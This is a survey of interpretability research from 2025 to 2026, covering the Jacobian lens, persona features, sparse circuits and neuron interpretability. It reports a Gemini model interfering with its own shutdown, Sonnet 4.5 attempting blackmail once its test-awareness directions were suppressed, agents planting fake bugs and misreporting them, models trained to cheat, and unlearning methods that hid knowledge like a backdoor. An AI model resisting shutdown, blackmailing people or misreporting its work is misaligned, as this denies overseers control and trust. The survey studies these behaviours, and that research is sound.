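Written reasoning can still affect the computation, because the model reads its own text. In the base-16 example, sentence 13 changed the answer. The studies with planted hints test only whether the model mentions the hint, and a model that fails to mention it might still depend on much of the rest of what it writes. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about steps the model can't do without writing them down than about its motives or about influences it had no need to mention.

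### Personas and emotions

A model's broad tendencies, such as a hostile or anxious manner, may be easier to explain than its individual sentences if those tendencies depend on a few internal variables. One such tendency is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated requests.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such fine-tuning. They found several features related to misbehaving characters. One, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and helped predict whether a fine-tuned model would show it. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

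This kind of explanation covers far more prompts than an attribution graph, but gives much less detail about each one. A high value for the feature suggests that a model may give harmful answers, without showing which answers or how later layers produce them. It also can't rule out misbehaviour that depends on something missing from the dictionary. Work on small models contributed the sparse autoencoder, which researchers had tried out on a one-layer transformer, but the persona feature had no counterpart there.

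Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, and models develop general representations of abstract concepts. The study identified "emotion vectors" in the model's activations and examined how they influence its behaviour (InfoQ, *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs*, 2026).

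The same direction represents an emotion whether the emotion belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. Finding fear in the activations therefore doesn't show that fear is driving the assistant's behavior, since the model may only be processing text about a frightened person. An emotion vector might help predict the tone of a new answer or the kind of mistake to expect, but it doesn't explain how the model writes the answer. Stanford's Luo Lab, commenting on the study, points out that researchers can inspect every component of a language model but don't know the principles by which the components work together.

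*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2026) looks for part of the missing mechanism, the components that produce emotional expression. Its input texts contain no emotion words, so any differences in activations when the model expresses different emotions should come from the model's own processing rather than the text it reads.

### A small set of words available to many processes

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a more general set of variables in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The team looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

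Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer l, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at one position affects the stream in the final layer at that position and every later one. They averaged these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_l. Then they calculated

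word scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Here h_l is the residual stream, W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate the model's general tendency to mention a concept from how it uses that concept in one text. Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the stream. The team calls the set of sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, the J-space.

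In one example, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Over 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

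Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the numbers. This is evidence against the idea that the "ant" direction already contains a bit of "6", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

The lens selects directions by their effect on output, so changing them would be expected to change what the model says. To test whether these directions matter more than other representations of the same concept, the researchers also derived concept vectors without the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The first column of results comes from asking the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The second comes from 90 prompts with an unstated step.

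| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers (per cent) | Expected new answer ranked first (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions | 88 | 60 |
| The part of the concept vector in the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| The remainder | 5 | 28 |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The part of the vector in the J-space had most of the effect, although it typically made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance in the first experiment and 10 to 15 per cent in the second.

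#### What the workspace covers

About 25 lens directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Their share of the computation could be larger, since a small signal can have large effects. The experiments give a better idea of what depends on these directions.

In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. The model therefore seems to write in a language using information about it that is separate from the word for it.

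The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. On school maths problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing intermediate steps reduces the need to hold them internally. The maths result is good evidence that written reasoning can do part of the computation, even though it may leave out what influenced the model.

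The lens can also reveal reactions that are absent from the text. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" became prominent in the J-space. The model still argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases.

They also placed Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario, where words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. After they removed directions of this kind, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour, but not the main one, since the model still refused in most runs and gave ethical reasons.

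Further training affects what the workspace contains. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the trained assistant while it was still processing the message. At the same point in the base model, which had not yet had assistant training, the lens showed words like "pain" and "feels", although both models gave similar answers. An explanation of a base model could therefore be wrong about when the assistant forms its response and what it bases that response on.

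#### Predictions on new inputs

According to the workspace account, a model reasons with representations of things it might say. If so, teaching it to say something when asked should also change how it behaves when nobody asks. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues added a question inviting reflection to each of 10,000 unfinished tasks and trained Haiku 4.5 only on ethical reflections written in reply.

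They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. The model had to summarise an agent's progress in 27 transcripts where the agent had looked for a software bug, found none and planted one itself. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real. On 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

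Training on ethical text might make a model more honest for other reasons, so the improvement alone is weak support for the theory. The follow-up provides more specific evidence, because removing directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the first score back to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged. The removal undid less of the improvement on the role-plays, raising that score to 0.23, so some of the change must have had another cause.

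Predictions about single swaps are less dependable. The researchers replaced one concept with another in 16 kinds of prompt, such as France with China in questions about capitals and languages. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the researchers can partly predict when the method will work. But they can't predict whether a given new task will use the J-space at all.

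The lens also worked on two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its J-space but not in a normal model's. These words were already common after the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating. They may partly reflect the content of those documents, so they don't necessarily show an intention to deceive. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem.

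#### What the lens leaves out

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they find almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers. They don't know whether the early layers contain no such concepts or the lens misses them. They also warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as writing in Spanish does.

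Outside checks of the study are limited so far. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the study's authors, and his team added some findings partly in response.

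The study takes some general ideas from work on small models, but no particular mechanism. It credits Elhage and colleagues with introducing the practice of treating parts of a transformer as linear, and it uses the superposition hypothesis to describe the J-space as a small subset of the model's feature directions. The team found the workspace by studying large models directly. It might have been less clear in smaller models, since larger ones tended to be better at holding a concept in mind on request.

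The lens would produce 125,000 lists of words for the 5,000-token answer, one for each token at each of the 25 layers the team usually examined. Producing them takes little compute, but they don't show how the concepts relate to one another. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has the eight legs, or which earlier sentence the spider came from.

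## Whether complete explanation remains the aim, 2025 and 2026

The Jacobian lens is useful even though it leaves most of a model unexplained. By 2025, many researchers had stopped aiming for a complete explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layperson's guide, describes how they gave up hope of finding one technique that would make language models readable. Others still want to explain whole models, and in late 2025 and 2026 some of them published evidence that this may be easier than it had seemed.

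Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations. Pragmatic interpretability is meant to help with particular safety tasks, while ambitious interpretability is meant to reach complete mechanistic understanding. The other four are developmental (how models learn), temporal (what causes their behaviour over time), introspective (models interpreting themselves) and automated. These four mostly concern where the evidence comes from, and a researcher could pursue any of them for pragmatic or ambitious reasons, so the dispute about aims is mainly between the first two.

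### The pragmatic position

Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition modulo 113, now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and his colleagues announced that their team had moved away from the goal of complete reverse-engineering. They now start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable proxy task, and judge methods by how well they perform on it. They try simple methods first. If reading the model's written reasoning or changing the prompt answers the question, they see no need to train a dictionary of features.

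One of their examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed directions in its activations associated with this recognition and checked whether it still behaved well. They didn't need to know how the model computes those directions or what most of its other activations mean.

The team had also investigated why a Gemini model sometimes interfered with an attempt to shut it down. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its assigned task. The interference stopped when the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, so looking for a "self-preservation" circuit would have been a mistake.

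The team's negative results on sparse autoencoders contributed to this change of direction. The autoencoders had looked good by the field's own measures, such as reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues still accept exploratory work, but want researchers to limit the time they spend on it and eventually test what they learn on a task.

### The case for ambition

Days later, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, argued the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program step by step. Without one, the programmer must insert print statements and guess from the output what went wrong. Such understanding matters most when two hypotheses predict the same visible behaviour. For example, an honest model and one pretending to be honest may give identical answers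 in every available test.

Gao also expects real understanding to stay useful longer. A detector that works on current models may rely on a correlation that disappears in the next generation, but someone who knows why it works is more likely to notice when it will stop working. He disputes the claim that ambitious research lacks feedback, since researchers can measure whether their circuits become smaller and more faithful.

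The pragmatists' best reply is that these measures can improve without helping anyone solve a problem outside interpretability, as happened with SAEs. But their own tasks have a similar weakness. Researchers can score a lie detector only on lies they already know about, and the model they worry about most may lie in a way their examples don't cover. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether it is riskier to rely on a method that passed tests on today's models or to wait for an explanation that may arrive too late.

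### Whether large models have short explanations

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the goal of complete mechanistic explanation in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather or a society, whose behaviour researchers can't usefully reduce to a few simple mechanisms. Meteorologists don't predict a storm by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise prefer to work top-down, finding directions in the activations that correspond to broad concepts such as honesty and then monitoring or changing them.

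They also argue that a short explanation would have to compress the model enormously. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A 300-page book takes up about 600 kilobytes, so a book that fully explained the model would be more than 200,000 times smaller than it. If a few pages of rules could reproduce what the model does, programmers might have been able to write those rules by hand, but decades of attempts to build intelligence that way fell far short of current models.

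This is a strong argument against a short complete explanation, but a complete explanation could be long. Programmers can look up any part of an operating system's source code and work out what it does, even though nobody can recite the whole. A long explanation helps only if its parts are fairly independent, so that a reader can understand one without needing all the others. Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with weather suggests that models may not divide into such parts. The ambitious researchers think models might, and only experiments can settle this.

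Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, including the study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Months of work on that study produced an explanation that partly failed when the answer letters changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott take such results as signs that the goal is unrealistic. A more optimistic reader could blame the tools, since the study used whole attention heads and MLP layers as its units.

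Researchers can study this disagreement in small models without waiting for someone to explain a frontier model. In a model with a known task, they can find out whether a missing part of an explanation is a second mechanism, a list of exceptions or an accumulation of small errors. Causal scrubbing revealed extra sources of information behind the induction heads, and the proofs about models that find the largest number revealed errors with no known structure. AlgZoo's models show that a network can have very few parameters and still be hard to explain. Even if no frontier model contains the same circuits, these findings show what researchers would have to check in one, though not whether large models are more or less orderly than small ones.

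### Training a model to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models meant to be easier to explain than ordinary ones. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, so most of each model's weights were zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron that reads from a stream with 2,000 entries would then have about two input connections instead of 2,000.

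This differs from a sparse autoencoder, which makes *activations* sparse in a separate network. Here the model itself has few connections, so there is no reconstruction that might differ from it. The limit on connections also discourages spreading a concept over many neurons, because every neuron that uses the concept would need a connection to all of them.

The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still reached a target loss when they fixed all the other parts at their average values. At a similar loss on general text, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models.

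One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal in its keys and the second neuron's signal in its values. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they remove the circuit's few connections.

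Another circuit determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the context, so the estimate depends on the context's length as well as the number of brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. From this mechanism, the researchers predicted that a long list would make the model underestimate the depth, and it did. Someone who knew only the task would have had no reason to expect this mistake.

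The target loss, however, measures how well a circuit does the task, not whether it agrees with the full model on every input. The tasks are also very simple, and choosing between two tokens resembles the narrow questions in earlier circuit studies.

Compute is a larger obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models with similar abilities. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its abilities and its interpretability, but developers are unlikely to train a frontier model that needs so much extra compute.

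The team therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained small networks, called bridges, to translate between the two models' activations at each layer, while also training the sparse model to work with the translations. In preliminary tests, they changed an interpretable activation in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, whose prediction shifted as expected. This suggests that the two models represent some of the same information, but it doesn't show that the dense model uses the sparse model's circuit, since very different procedures can use the same information. Bridges could become more useful if each covered only a narrow set of behaviours that matter for safety, because the sparse model could then be much smaller than the dense one.

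### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Sparse training and sparse autoencoders are both based on the assumption that the neurons of an ordinary model are unsuitable as units of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons at every token position.

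They used four kinds of sentence that end just before a verb. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb should agree with "athlete", not with "managers". They paired each sentence with one whose subject differed in number. The team chose circuits using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others, measuring the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs.

They gave each circuit two scores, which they call faithfulness and completeness. Suppose this difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when every unit under study has its average value. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

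Two changes made the neuron circuits much smaller than in earlier comparisons. The first was to measure neurons inside the MLP layer instead of the layer's output. The layer multiplies each neuron's value by a vector with 4,096 entries before adding the result to the residual stream, so one active neuron can change every entry of the output and be counted as thousands of small contributions. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries.

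The team also changed how it estimated each neuron's effect. Testing every neuron by ablation would take too long, so researchers usually multiply the change in a neuron's value by a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change. In a non-linear model, this estimate can be wrong. Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies an input x by a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on x. For x = 2, that number is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is too high. Freezing the number at 0.88 gives the correct 1.76.

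The method, called RelP, applies this idea throughout the model. It also freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors, and where the model multiplies two signals, it divides the credit equally between them. Arora and colleagues used these approximations only to select neurons, then tested the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed. The SAE-based circuits could include error terms, which neurons don't need, so the comparison didn't disadvantage SAEs in that respect.

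The team reports additional results on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It also traced how an instruction-trained version of Llama answers a question like the one about Dallas and Austin. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. The intermediate step that Lindsey and colleagues found with a transcoder can therefore be found in another model without using one.

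The result about verbs shows that neurons are as sparse as SAE features on this task, but not that people can understand them. A list of 200 neurons might still be unreadable. Subject–verb agreement is also an easy case, and Schiffman found a single direction that controls it in GPT-2. Both scores, like the score for the indirect-object circuit, average over sentences before dividing, which can hide failures on particular sentences.

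### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire makes the much broader claim that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks. He calls this a working hypothesis. In 2020 he co-wrote the essay *Zoom In*, which helped establish the idea that some neurons combine unrelated things.

The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked again and decided that it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because almost any two objects have something in common. A description gains support when it correctly predicts how the neuron responds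 to images that weren't used to come up with it.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear to mix meanings arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. One language-model neuron began with "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

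Superposition, by contrast, would make such groupings largely arbitrary. Researchers could test the two explanations by training a model again from new random weights. Similar groupings should return if they follow relations between concepts, but they should often change if they are arbitrary. Snapshots from training could also show whether a neuron's meanings branch off one after another.

Cammarata's main experiment concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. In a new model with the same size and training data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep networks learn, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, they should have remained in the new model, which had no more neurons than the old one. This is good evidence against a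 simple shortage in InceptionV1. It doesn't rule out superposition in language models, which have to represent far more concepts, or contradict the toy models, in which superposition certainly occurs.

### Why 1.7 and 90 per cent aren't comparable

In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI tried to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically, but only 1.7 per cent passed. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he preliminarily estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work on his blog, thezvi, but warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

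In the 2023 test, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. A neuron counted towards the 1.7 per cent only if the correlation between the predicted and real activations was above 0.7, the level at which the predictions explain about half of the variance.

A neuron with a single meaning can easily fail this test. For example, a neuron might be active on 10 of 100 tokens, all 10 about Colorado, with values from 1 to 10. If the description is "Colorado" and 20 of the 100 tokens are about Colorado, the simulator predicts the same positive value for those 20 and zero for the rest. The correlation is 0.58, so the neuron fails, although anyone who looked at the tokens would say that it has one main meaning. The simulator has no information about which Colorado tokens activate the neuron or how strongly.

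Cammarata's figure of 70 per cent therefore reflects a more lenient criterion, applied with much better AI tools. His sample size is a minor concern, because with 500 neurons, random variation would shift the figure by only about 4 percentage points either way.

The Qwen figure also uses a different unit. A neuron in Qwen or Llama computes

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the residual stream after normalisation, and g and u are the neuron's two learned input directions. A positive result adds the neuron's output vector to the stream, and a negative result subtracts it. Each sign is one pole. If a neuron is positive for cooking and negative for tax law, it has two unrelated meanings, one for each pole.

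Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles, so a remainder of 2 to 4 per cent is between 66,000 and 131,000 poles. That may be acceptable for learning what the model usually does, but it is a problem for ruling out a hidden behaviour, because those poles are an obvious place for one to be.

### Responses

Some readers were very enthusiastic. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the essay might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, so praise from its staff isn't entirely independent. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. thezvi also quotes a post that places Leo Gao, a leading advocate of ambitious interpretability, among those who thought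 the work was merely fine.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. More examples would not easily answer this objection, because a sufficiently broad description can cover nearly anything. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and the Bengali text also fit. That is persuasive for this neuron, but it also shows how hard an investigator may look for a common theme when he expects one. A fair test would give the same investigator random combinations of neurons and count how often he finds a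 theme in those.

The essay's promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It addresses this problem by including random directions as baselines. It also tests descriptions in several ways, such as using them to detect which texts activate a neuron, simulate its values, and write new inputs that should activate it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. The simulation test is closer to the 2023 standard than a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning is.

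Tigges and colleagues also trace what neurons do within small circuits and group these uses into modes. A neuron may have one mode, mostly one, or several. One neuron represents Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. It would count as a neuron with one main meaning, which describes its usual role reasonably well but its rare uses poorly.

Explaining only the strong activations would similarly miss some weak ones that the model depends on. When the team made the activations sparser, it had to restore some "double-negative" ones to preserve the model's reasoning. These occur when both factors in the formula above are negative, and their product is often small because SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

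### Names, circuits and predictions

Cammarata's figures concern whether people can *name* what a neuron responds to. Whether they can depends on whether they look at the neuron's inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes two unrelated topics, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, so its output has a single meaning. An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

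Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, used the Jacobian lens to interpret neurons' outputs. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. This makes it more plausible that researchers could describe a neuron once and use the description wherever its output goes. However, a neuron's output may contain things the lens doesn't show, such as concepts that no single token expresses.

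Naming individual neurons doesn't explain how they work together. Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world, but only when a neuron for socks is also active. Both neurons could be named correctly without revealing the plan. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion possible pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups, so nobody can check all combinations one by one.

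Cammarata suggests that explaining a whole network may turn out to be easier than explaining a chosen part, such as deception. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as solved entries do in a crossword. If he is right, this would be a strong reply to Nanda, because an unexpected use of a neuron would conflict with the explanation of the rest of the network. But a crossword has one intended solution, and Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that fitted a tiny network equally well. Cammarata also describes his most optimistic conclusion as highly speculative.

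Tracing a circuit is the right kind of answer to Nanda's example because it records which neurons act together. Arora and colleagues did this for verbs and state capitals, working backwards from an output they already knew they wanted to explain. Their method therefore wouldn't find a harmful combination that never became active on the prompts they examined. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so the circuit is readable, but removing a few of them won't remove the fact.

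Predicting behaviour is a further step. Tigges and colleagues call a neuron predictable when a description helps to predict when it will be active. Predicting what the model will write requires knowing how all the active neurons and attention heads combine, token after token. Among the results here, the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues comes closest, because they used the mechanism to predict a mistake, though the model was small and had unusually few connections.

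Neurons have had mixed success on the practical tasks that the pragmatists favour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons from their descriptions and outputs, without training anything or using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by fine-tuning.

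In their last case study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about it, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. Changes in individual neurons helped to show how the methods did this. Test scores alone would not have shown whether a model still contained the knowledge.
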